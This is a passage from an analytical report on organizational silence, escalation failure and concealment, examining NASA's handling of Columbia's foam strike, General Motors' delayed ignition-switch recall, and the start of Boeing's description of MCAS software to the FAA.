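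In a much larger study, the psychologist Michael Knoll and colleagues surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries. Their questionnaire, which they tested in 21 languages, measures four motives for silence: fear, resignation, concern for others and self-interest. They designed it to compare these motives across cultures, not to measure how often silence hides a danger.

All these studies rely on what employees say about themselves. The 40 MBA students had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with a grievance. The researchers did not interview the students' bosses, so they could not tell whether those bosses would have retaliated, or whether they feared criticism, as managers do according to the theory. People can also misremember why they kept quiet, or give a more flattering reason. And no survey can establish what would have happened if someone had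 spoken. Records made at the time are better evidence, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had e-mails, mission logs and tapes of the managers' meetings.

### The foam strike and three requests for pictures

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, for a research mission. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon protected its front edge. The board concluded that the foam had breached this edge near the eighth panel. During re-entry, superheated air flowed through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

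Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, much as it had once accepted eroded O-rings. Two flights before Columbia's, foam from the same part of the tank had dented a cover on a booster. NASA approved the next launch partly because foam had never endangered a shuttle. Linda Ham attended the launch review and later chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of Columbia's flight. On January 21 she told her superior in an e-mail that the reasoning "was lousy then and still is".

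The analysts who spotted the strike on January 17 could not see clearly where the foam hit, partly because one tracking camera had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus. They sent a video clip to hundreds of people at NASA and its contractors. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage.

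A Boeing engineer ran a model called Crater, which the engineer had used only twice before. Earlier tests had checked Crater against debris of up to three cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times that size. The model predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. A similar model, based on tests with ice, suggested that the foam could have penetrated the carbon panels if it hit them at more than 15 degrees. The team discounted this too, because foam is less dense than ice. The team knew how uncertain these judgments were and wanted pictures of the shuttle from military telescopes or satellites.

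| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale called a Defense Department representative on January 22 |
| January 21 | Bob White of United Space Alliance, for employees on the debris team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration in Houston | Austin called another Defense Department office the same day |
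| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, the debris team's NASA co-chair | Paul Shack, an engineering manager in Houston | Shack told Rocha the next day that shuttle managers were not seeking outside help |

In his e-mail, Rocha asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for help. Without better pictures, he wrote, the team's answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He sent the request through his own engineering department because the mission's managers had taken little part in the team's work. This route weakened the request, because those managers saw it as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

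On the morning of January 22, the military began looking for equipment that could photograph Columbia. Austin told Ham about the inquiries, and she telephoned several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, whose job was to analyze the strike. NASA withdrew its request for pictures within 90 minutes of making it.

Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its experiments. According to notes the board obtained, she also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see. The board found no sign that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out.

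### When engineers had to prove the danger

A manager at United Space Alliance told Pam Madera, the debris team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team needed pictures to find out whether the wing was badly damaged, but had to show that it might be before it could get them. Robert Lund had described the same reversal of the burden of proof after Challenger, when he said Thiokol had been asked to prove that it was not ready to launch.

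The team also mistook the refusal for a final answer to its own request, when Ham had been responding mainly to the inquiries by Hale and Austin. Rocha then drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warning of "potentially grave hazards". In it, he reminded the recipients of the NASA posters that urged staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

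Rocha did not want to jump the chain of command, he later told the board. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to seek pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the managers would not change their minds without definitive data. He was following two of the rules that Detert and Edmondson later described, by refusing to go over his superiors' heads and waiting for solid evidence.

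Other people softened the message or narrowed its audience. The debris team considered adding a slide to its presentation saying that it wanted pictures, but decided against it. Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires, in case heat had damaged the wheels. He sent the favorable results to a wide group in Houston, but the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. This pattern fits the research on the mum effect, though the board did not establish why Daugherty chose those recipients.

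So many engineers came to the debris team's briefing on January 24 that some had to stand in the hallway. Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room, then condensed the 40-minute briefing to about three minutes for Ham's meeting and showed none of the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" but no sign that heat would burn through the wing. Ham asked whether that meant the damage would only require repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody at the meeting asked a technical question about the analysis.

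The charts might not have helped much. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of information, examined one of them for the board. According to its title, the test data indicated "conservatism". The engineers' most important reservation was that the foam, as they then believed, was 640 times larger than the test debris. They put this only at the bottom of the slide, where a busy manager could easily miss it.

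Members of the debris team described defensive silence when they told investigators that they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they contradicted the prevailing view. By January 27 most structural engineers in Houston still wanted pictures but had given up trying to meet the "mandatory" standard, which is closer to acquiescent silence. Rocha's silence in the last days of the mission may have been partly a sincere change of mind, since on January 26, after Boeing's analysts told him they were confident in their work, he wrote to his superiors that there was "no safety of flight" issue.

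Silence explains only the later part of the failure. Engineers and contractors had asked for pictures through three routes in the mission's first week, so the initial failure was one of escalation. Once they believed the answer was no, their reluctance to speak up made it less likely that anyone would correct the mistake.

The case is also weak evidence for the first part of Morrison and Milliken's theory. Shuttle managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the tiles but not on the carbon panels, who told them that any damage would be a repair job. They sought no other opinion. Managers who dread criticism might behave this way, but so might managers who are sure they are right, and it is unclear from the records which they were.

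### Whether the cancellation was suppression

Ham's conduct looks bad in several respects. She knew that NASA had a poor justification for flying after the earlier foam loss, and a serious new foam problem would have delayed the next mission, for which she shared responsibility. She said publicly that she had not known the debris team wanted pictures, but the board thought Austin had probably mentioned White's call to her, which White had made because of his employees' concerns. She also signed the official minutes of the January 24 meeting, which omitted the discussion of the foam.

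About an hour after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and another manager by e-mail whether NASA could say that foam was too light to ever endanger a shuttle. Austin replied "NO" that afternoon. He listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas and explained that foam damage could destroy part of the structure during re-entry. Ham had this warning with ten days of the flight left, but the request for pictures stayed cancelled.

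Even a bad decision by Ham would be suppression only if she understood that the wing was probably in danger and wanted to keep others from finding out. Her question to Austin suggests that she was looking for reassurance, but she asked it in writing and of someone who was free to say no. Hundreds of people had the video of the strike. Mission Control sent it to the crew with a message saying there was "absolutely no concern for entry", and reporters were already asking about the strike. The mission log recorded McCormack's assessment the same morning that the minutes omitted it. On January 29 a senior official at headquarters agreed to accept pictures from the military, though only at low priority, and the military never took any.

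The board did not set out to judge personal guilt, so the fact that it accused no one of concealment proves little. The e-mails are better evidence, and they show that managers recognized that foam could in principle destroy a shuttle but did not believe that this piece had done so. The board wrote that their methods had "unknowingly imposed barriers" to dissent. Although Ham declined to look at the wing, nothing she wrote suggests that she thought serious damage likely, as willful blindness would require. On this evidence the cancellation was a negligent escalation failure, since she would have learned who wanted the pictures and why from a single call to the debris team.

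Her belief that nothing could be done was also untested. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew. By working around the clock, it could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to launch by February 10. Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until February 15, when the canisters that remove carbon dioxide from the air would have run out. NASA considered a rescue challenging but feasible. It rated the alternative, having astronauts stuff the hole with metal and ice, as high risk.

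The rescue plan required NASA to confirm catastrophic wing damage before the seventh day of the flight, January 22, which was also the day Ham cancelled the request for pictures. Even if she had let the request proceed, the pictures might have come too late. The five days between Page's request and Hale's telephone call may have mattered more than the 90 minutes that have attracted most of the blame.

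### Why the reforms after Challenger did not prevent the accident

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended all the important meetings about Columbia but had been largely silent. The Board had expected a much stronger safety system than the one the Rogers Commission criticized in 1986, after the Challenger accident. Communication problems had also recurred, and managers had again taken past successes as proof of safety. Pressure to meet a launch schedule had returned too. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and planned four flights in the last five months before that date, a workload comparable to the one just before the Challenger accident.

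The loss of Columbia in 2003 is harder to excuse than the loss of Challenger in 1986. The officials who approved Challenger's launch had not heard about the engineers' objections, whereas everyone in charge of Columbia's mission knew about the foam strike. They did not know how worried the engineers were or how little the analysis could rule out, and better incident reporting would not have fixed that.

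After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programs it oversaw. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, created a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but its head did not get that authority. Safety staff at the space centers still got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". It suggested funding safety work centrally, which NASA never did.

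Later changes weakened the system further. In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Three years later, after several close calls, an independent team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify greater risk. In 2002 another outside group proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. By then one official in Houston advised the shuttle program on safety, represented both the space center and headquarters, and was expected to independently review the same work.

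NASA had created the new headquarters office to check the shuttle program's judgment. On January 22, during Columbia's flight, Mike Card, a manager there, spoke to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, about the possibility of having the military photograph the shuttle. O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

NASA had channels for complaints, including an anonymous safety reporting system, as well as the posters that Rocha quoted. But Rocha needed someone with authority to order a picture, not a way to report misconduct in secret. The people with that authority had already decided that the foam was harmless.

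The reforms had also focused on the Challenger accident. Managers paid close attention to the engines and boosters, and foam seemed minor by comparison. The problem database did little to correct this, because it included only the foam strikes that NASA had formally classified as anomalies. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of Challenger since 1996, while NASA had no comparable program for new engineers or future managers. The Navy program also told its leaders that they had to examine a decision critically themselves if nobody dissented.

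The board traced the accident partly to years of tight budgets and changing political priorities, as Vaughan had done for the Challenger accident. Its main organizational recommendation was an independent engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. This authority might have grounded the shuttle after the earlier foam loss, because someone without a schedule to meet would have had to accept the reasoning that Ham called lousy before the shuttle could fly again. It is less certain that the authority would have persuaded Rocha to send his e-mail.

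## Scattered knowledge and the General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling small cars whose ignition could switch off while they were moving, which also disabled the airbags. A GM engineer had approved the switch twelve years earlier, knowing that it turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. Everyone in charge of Columbia's last flight had known about the foam strike, but at GM the important facts were scattered among engineers, committees, lawyers, a parts supplier and the police, and for years nobody at the company put them together.

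Two official accounts of the delay mostly concern different times, though they disagree about the last period. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated for GM, described "a series of individual and organizational failures" and found no one who had deliberately hidden a known safety problem. The next year GM admitted to federal prosecutors that it had failed to tell its regulator about the defect for nearly two years.

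### A switch that turned too easily

Turning an ignition key from one position to the next takes a certain torque, or twisting force. In these cars the required torque was so low that a heavy key ring, a pothole or a bump from the driver's knee could move the key from Run to Accessory. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags could no longer inflate. The same fault made a crash more likely and more dangerous. The driver had to remember to shift into neutral or park before restarting the engine.

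GM installed the switch in the Saturn Ion from the 2003 model year, the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2005 and several related models, about 2.6 million cars in all. By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, but that month IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the toll at 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries.

GM wanted a switch that turned smoothly, like those in European cars. In January 2002 the supplier, Delphi, tested samples, and every set fell below the specified torque. According to Fortune (2014), Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, could either accept it or delay production to change it. He had already spent months on other faults in the same part. He approved it, and signed an e-mail to Delphi "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio". Valukas concluded that DeGiorgio made this decision alone, and that GM's later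 investigators did not learn of it until 2013.

Delphi's chief executive, Rodney O'Neal, disputed that the part was substandard. In a statement printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), he argued that the original torque figure was only a "target" and that GM's approval had set the final specification. His argument may affect Delphi's liability, but it does not help GM, whose engineer had lowered the requirement without telling the people who would later investigate the cars.

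### How stalling became a matter of convenience

Ion drivers complained of stalling almost as soon as the car went on sale, and Cobalt drivers soon did too. One engineer classified the first Cobalt stall in GM's problem-tracking system as a customer convenience issue, and GM's committees accepted the label, reasoning that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014) quotes Valukas's summary that they considered the problem "annoying but not particularly problematic".

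The label affected how GM treated the cost of a repair. A retired GM product investigator told Bloomberg Businessweek, in an article the senators reprinted, that GM never let staff show the cost of a part when deciding on a safety recall. A repair for the customer's convenience had to be worth the money. Engineers therefore spent 2004 and 2005 debating whether fixes were cost-effective, and GM rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Instead, it sent dealers a bulletin with tips for customers.

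The engineers who made these decisions did not understand that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags. Valukas called this amazing, since their own company had designed the car. The label was questionable even apart from the airbag problem. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* notes that carmakers had recalled vehicles for stalling more than 300 times, and that GM itself had fought and lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect.

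GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told senators that the industry did not then regard stalling by itself as a safety problem. Some support for this comes from Senator Edward Markey, who cited Valukas's report in describing a 2004 meeting at which GM and federal officials agreed that a stall was not necessarily dangerous. GM also defended its view in public. In June 2005 a New York Times reviewer described a Cobalt cutting out, and a GM spokesman replied that the car was "still controllable". The engineers misjudged the risk, but they weren't hiding the stalls.

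At least one GM employee disagreed with them. In October 2005 she was driving a new Chevrolet Impala home when she hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour and lost all power, and another car had to swerve around her. She reported it in an e-mail printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). "I think this is a serious safety problem," she wrote, and said she was "thinking big recall". Her car was a different model, so the e-mail doesn't show that anyone understood the Cobalt's airbags. It is a clear case of escalation failure, because she described the danger in writing and proposed a stronger switch, but GM didn't recall that Impala until June 2014, almost nine years later.

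### Committees that left no record

GM had a committee that should have noticed the connection with the airbags. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that this committee, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car to recognize when a fault in one system affected another. In November 2004, engineers presented possible solutions to two committees, but neither presentation led to action. According to Insurance Journal, a product safety team also tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

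When Valukas's team asked why GM had closed its investigation of the Cobalt in 2005, they found no notes of the meeting, and everyone who had attended said somebody else was responsible. Witnesses called this habit the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point outward at others. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes Valukas blaming "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees".

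The "GM nod" differs from organizational silence because the people in the room have heard the concern and may even have endorsed it, so a hotline would not help much. GM lacked a named person who had to fix the switch by a certain date.

There was silence at GM too. Steven Oakley, a quality manager who reviewed a 2005 memo on the Cobalt's ignition, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed GM had forced out his predecessor, Courtland Kelley, for doing so. Kelley had complained for years about defects such as leaking fuel lines and sued GM in 2003 under a whistleblower law. GM denied wrongdoing, and a judge dismissed the case on procedural grounds. Kelley kept his salary but, according to a friend, had no prospect of promotion. Oakley had worked for Kelley, and his reluctance is what Morrison and Milliken's theory would predict.

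Valukas also found that staff were wary of putting safety concerns on paper. Oakley drafted a bulletin to dealers that contained the word "stall". Bloomberg Businessweek reported that GM's product investigators removed this "hot" word, which was likely to attract regulators' attention. Even if the investigators sincerely believed that the stalls were harmless, choosing words so that a regulator won't ask questions is more than a mistake, because it is meant to keep the regulator uninformed. Their conduct falls between silence and deliberate suppression, which would require that they also understood the danger.

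### A stronger switch under the old part number

In January 2006, at GM's direction, Delphi submitted a revised switch with a spring that made the key harder to turn. It was the spring in Delphi's original drawings. DeGiorgio approved the change in April. The new switch still fell short of the original specification, but far fewer drivers reported airbag failures in cars that had it.

DeGiorgio did not give the revised switch a new part number, so anyone at GM who looked up the part would have concluded that all the cars had the same switch. Investigators spent years trying to understand why the accident record changed so sharply around the 2008 model year. People asked DeGiorgio four times whether the switch had changed, and he said no each time.

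Valukas told the Senate in writing that DeGiorgio had approved the change without a new part number, "thereby concealing the change". That describes the omission's effect but doesn't establish DeGiorgio's motive. Some evidence supports an innocent explanation. O'Neal testified that only about 40 percent of the roughly 120,000 engineering changes Delphi made in 2013 came with a new part number. DeGiorgio also did not hide the 2006 change from everyone, because other GM employees received e-mails about it with a spreadsheet of upcoming changes. The e-mails referred to "tooling tweaks" and never mentioned torque. When a congressman asked whether the engineers had chosen such words to disguise a safety problem, Valukas said that GM's engineers had not.

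GM's rules required a new part number for any change in a part's fit, form or function. DeGiorgio conceded to Valukas's team that his change met this rule and that he should have assigned a new number. His later denials of the change are harder to excuse than the missing number. An engineer can easily skip paperwork, but by 2011 the people asking him about the switch were trying to explain fatal crashes. If he remembered the change, he misled them knowingly. It seems unlikely that he had forgotten work on a part that had given him so much trouble, though no document in the public hearings settles what he remembered.

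In 2006 DeGiorgio, like his colleagues, probably did not know about the airbags, so he was at worst hiding an engineering shortcut, not a known danger. If he knew his denials after 2011 were false, they would be deliberate suppression, but not a cover-up, because nobody above him directed or approved them and his superiors were among the people he misled.

Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that Valukas attributed the problem, and how long it lasted, largely to DeGiorgio, a "single engineer". That is fair for the years of confusion about model years, but not for the whole delay. More than a year before DeGiorgio approved the stronger spring, the committees knew that the Cobalt stalled and decided not to fix it. GM could also have discovered the change at any time by taking apart an old switch and a new one. An expert working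 for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in Georgia, did this for a lawsuit, after GM had been investigating the airbags for years without trying it.

### What a state trooper had worked out by 2007

In October 2006 a Cobalt left the road in Wisconsin and hit a grove of trees, killing two of the three young women in the car. Keith Young, a state trooper, investigated and noted that the front airbags had not inflated and that the ignition had apparently moved from Run to Accessory before the impact. The police report linked the two facts and mentioned GM's 2005 bulletin to dealers.

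GM had this report by February 2007. Its claims administrator put the report in what staff called a "rumor file". GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, said the usual search terms did not reach that file. A paralegal took the report out once, to send a copy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Computer specialists hired by Valukas's team found that nobody else in GM's legal department opened the report until about March 2014.

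This is evidence of confusion rather than concealment, even though it looks terrible for GM. The company had given the document to the agency most likely to act on it, NHTSA, which did not act either. By then NHTSA also had reports from its own contractors on two fatal Cobalt crashes in which the ignition had turned off and the airbags had failed. One report, by researchers at Indiana University, was publicly available, but GM did not obtain it until 2012, when an expert for a family suing the company supplied it.

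GM's own staff came to the same conclusion slowly, and the news took even longer to reach the top of the company:

| Date | What happened inside GM |
|---|---|
| 2007 | NHTSA raises the airbag failures at a meeting, and GM's legal team assigns an investigator |
| 2009 | Engineers learn that the airbags depend on whether the car's power is on |
| October 2010 | Outside lawyers warn that a jury might award punitive damages over the Cobalt |
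| July 2011 | The outside lawyers repeat the warning, and staff suspect the switch |
| April 2012 | The lawyers warn a third time |
| April 2013 | The Melton family's lawyer confronts DeGiorgio with two different switches, and GM receives a fourth warning |
| October 2013 | GM's own outside expert confirms that the switches differ |
| December 2013 | Managers consider a recall and do not order one |
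| January 31, 2014 | Barra learns that the ignition switch is at fault |
| First week of February 2014 | Millikin learns of the recall and the airbag failures |

Courts award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, so the lawyers' warnings should have alarmed anyone who read them. Senator Claire McCaskill had Millikin confirm all four warnings, then asked Barra why Millikin still had his job. Barra answered that senior lawyers who had brought Millikin many other issues had not brought him this one, and that GM no longer employed them. Millikin later required that he review any case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled or tried it.

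Millikin also testified at a Senate hearing that nobody had told the board of directors about the lawyers' warnings. Shareholders later sued the directors over this failure. Huddleston relayed an anonymous source's claim that the directors never received any internal reports on the switch. That claim is consistent with Millikin's testimony, but it reached the public at third hand.

### What Valukas concluded

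Valukas's team conducted more than 350 interviews in about 70 days, some of them lasting two days. They collected 41 million documents and copied hard drives, including those of top executives. They also searched the files of every chief executive from the period to find out what the leaders knew.

At the House hearing in June 2014, the subcommittee's chairman asked Valukas, who was under oath, to define a cover-up. Valukas replied that his team had looked for individuals who "knew that they had a safety issue, and took steps to conceal" it. "We did not find that," he said. He had also agreed that one employee acting alone could commit a cover-up. His definition is therefore close to what this report calls deliberate suppression. He was telling Congress that nobody at GM, alone or with others, had knowingly hidden a safety problem with the Cobalt from anyone else.

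Valukas was more cautious in his written testimony to the Senate a month later. He did not repeat his statement that there had been no cover-up, and he left questions of guilt to others. He said that GM's staff had recognized by 2011 that the switch might be to blame, and that the inquiry had then "languished".

Valukas confirmed to the House that Barra, the former chief executive Rick Wagoner and Millikin had gone years without knowing about the danger. Barra testified that she heard in December 2013 that staff were studying a problem with the Cobalt, and learned only on January 31 that it was the switch. At least two people close to her had known something earlier. GM's director of vehicle safety had made decisions about the stalls in 2004, and an executive who joined the airbag inquiry in 2012 reported directly to Barra for part of that time. She testified that neither had told her. The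 search of executives' files makes her account more credible than a denial alone. Her account also points to a serious fault in how GM worked, as Representative Diana DeGette told her, because Barra had run global product development from 2011 and the safety staff were in her chain of command.

Fortune (2014) reported that GM dismissed 15 employees after the inquiry for misconduct or failing to act. Some left with payments they had not previously earned.

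### What GM admitted in 2015

In September 2015 GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file criminal charges but drop them if the company keeps to the terms. GM was charged with one count of scheming to conceal material facts from NHTSA and one of wire fraud. It agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor for its safety practices. Courthouse News reported that, in a 115-paragraph statement of facts, GM acknowledged misleading its regulator and the public.

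*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarizes that statement and the charges. By the spring of 2012, GM employees investigating the airbag failures had learned that the switch could cause them in at least some Cobalts, and they knew of several deaths. Certain supervisors and lawyers knew as well. Federal rules required carmakers to report a safety defect within five days, but GM took about 20 months.

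Besides waiting, GM's staff took steps to keep the airbag inquiry "offline", outside the company's normal recall process. At least twice, employees gave presentations to NHTSA on how promptly GM dealt with safety defects, while colleagues knew about a deadly defect that GM had not reported. Until the spring of 2013, GM's dealers also sold used cars containing the switch, with certificates from GM that the ignition systems met all safety standards. The company never corrected its public assurance from 2005.

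These admissions deserve more weight than an accusation would, because GM's board approved the agreement and the company conceded facts against its own interest. But GM and the prosecutors negotiated the text, and it was never tested at trial. The charges were against the company, and the announcement did not name the employees who had delayed the recall. The Transportation Secretary said that GM had "actively concealed the truth", but what GM admitted in the agreement was that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers. Some employees understood the whole connection by 2012, so the case did not depend on the collective knowledge doctrine, which allows adding together what different employees each knew.

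### How confusion turned into concealment

Before 2012, almost everyone who handled the problem lacked a fact that somebody else had. The engineers who studied the stalls in 2005 didn't know about the airbags. The investigators who later studied the airbags didn't know that the switch had changed, so they thought they had to explain why newer Cobalts did so much better with what seemed to be the same part.

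That puzzle was real, but GM did not need to solve it before warning anyone. Once the investigators knew that the switch could disable the airbags in some model years, GM could have recalled those cars and continued to study the rest. The prosecutors also said that GM should have moved quickly to recall at least the cars that were certain to need it.

To an outsider, GM would have looked much the same in the summer of 2012 as in the summer of 2010. The inquiry was open, nobody had set a deadline and there was no recall. But by 2012 the staff understood more. People who are used to a slow process can easily continue with it after they learn something that makes the delay wrong, without ever deciding to start hiding the truth. The long confusion may even have made it harder to stop, because reporting the defect meant contradicting what GM had told the public in 2005 and explaining why it had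 missed the cause of so many crashes. This is partly an inference, but it fits the prosecutors' account, in which staff held back the recall until they had a complete explanation and a plan for presenting it.

Valukas had made a similar distinction in his House testimony. He said that an investigator who leaves a case with no deadline in the queue is not covering anything up, but that deliberately slowing work on a safety problem would be a cover-up. He did not think anyone at GM had done that. GM's own admissions are better evidence for the period after the spring of 2012, and they suggest that some employees had. They understood the danger, kept it out of the process that would have led to a report, and left the regulator with a false impression. That is deliberate suppression, even if they always intended to tell NHTSA eventually.

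The prosecutors' announcement mentions supervisors and lawyers but no senior executive, so GM's handling of the defect was not clearly a cover-up in the narrow sense. The announcement does not contradict Valukas's finding that Barra learned of the defect only weeks before the recall.

### Whether GM's own lawyers could judge the company

GM gave the inquiry to its own outside law firm while the company was under criminal investigation. A firm that hopes to keep a client has a reason to avoid accusing that client's staff of a crime. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) regarded the report as a defense against criminal charges. It complained that Valukas had interviewed no one about a 2001 decision to use a shorter plunger in the switch, when a longer one would have held the key more firmly. It also complained that he had ignored more than 2,000 claims of death or injury that GM had reported to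 NHTSA.

Valukas's evidence had other gaps. Delphi did not let him interview its employees and gave him limited documents, though he told the Senate in July that he was satisfied the report was complete. He had also written to the main lawyers suing GM, but none replied. He therefore had only GM's own e-mails and its outside lawyers to rely on when he tried to establish whether the company had withheld evidence in lawsuits.

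In the report's defense, investigators outside GM could check it against the documents. The House committee examined more than a million pages and interviewed key staff from GM and NHTSA, and its chairman, Fred Upton, said its investigation tracked Valukas's findings. GM shared results with federal prosecutors during the inquiry, including some material it could have kept confidential as legal advice, and the prosecutors praised the "unvarnished facts" they received. The public cannot check the report this way. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Millikin to publish the documents Valukas had used, Millikin refused.

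The report is therefore reliable on what people wrote and when, since officials with their own copies of the documents found little to correct. It is less reliable on what people intended, where the firm's ties to GM matter most and prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion. Valukas's criticisms of GM are easier to trust than his reassurances because his firm had nothing to gain by inventing criticisms.

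GM's answers to formal inquiries from NHTSA show how much Valukas's assignment left out. NHTSA had asked what the company knew about the causes of fatal crashes. According to a New York Times article that senators discussed at the July hearing, GM answered some inquiries by claiming attorney-client privilege or saying that it had not assessed the cause, and one by saying that it "opts not to respond". Senator Barbara Boxer called this a cover-up. Valukas said his team had read the inquiries, but only to find out why the recall took so long. The answers show that GM's staff were willing to keep information from the regulator, in at least one case well before the spring of 2012, but they don't prove that whoever wrote them knew about the switch.

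## Deliberate concealment and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software that most MAX pilots had never heard of. The GM employees who kept the ignition defect from their regulator seem to have drifted into doing so after years of confusion. Boeing employees, by contrast, had agreed on how to describe the software to outsiders, and written down their reasons, almost four years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane.

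The Democratic majority of the House committee that investigated the crashes concluded that Boeing had a "culture of concealment". Boeing admitted only that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA, and a jury later acquitted one of them.

### What concealment requires

The committee's word, "concealment", corresponds to deliberate suppression. To establish it, an investigator needs evidence that a particular person knew a fact, understood why it mattered, and acted, or chose not to act, so that someone else would not learn it.

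Intent is usually the hardest of these elements to prove, because a deliberate omission looks the same as an oversight. An unsent draft of a notice can help, because whoever wrote it at least considered sending it. Instructions to describe something differently inside and outside the company can also help.

Boeing had strong financial reasons to say little about the software, but this is not enough to show deliberate concealment, because the same reasons could have led its employees to believe sincerely that there was little to say. People can deliberately hide a fact that no regulation requires them to report, but their silence is then weaker evidence of intent, because people who work from a list of required disclosures leave out many things without thinking about them.

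### Why the software threatened the training plan

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines farther forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. In a steep turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column become easier to pull back, which the rules do not allow.

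Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found they weren't good enough, and turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian flight.

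Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. The FAA ranks training for such a switch from Level A, which may mean only reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required a simulator. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

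Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, called Level B pilot training, which doesn't require a simulator, a "design objective" in an interview for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013 managers rejected a backup speed indicator partly because it might have required simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots wouldn't need a simulator, two years before the FAA decided.

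MCAS threatened this plan. In May 2013, Teal's list of open risks included a change to the autopilot, caused by MCAS, that might push training above Level B. The same month, another group of employees met to discuss what to call the system. They worried that emphasizing it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name MCAS inside Boeing and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also adjusts the stabilizer. An entry in a company database also mentioned cost, because every new "buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training.

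The group asked one of Boeing's authorized representatives to approve the plan, and the representative agreed. Authorized representatives are Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf, and they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests in that work.

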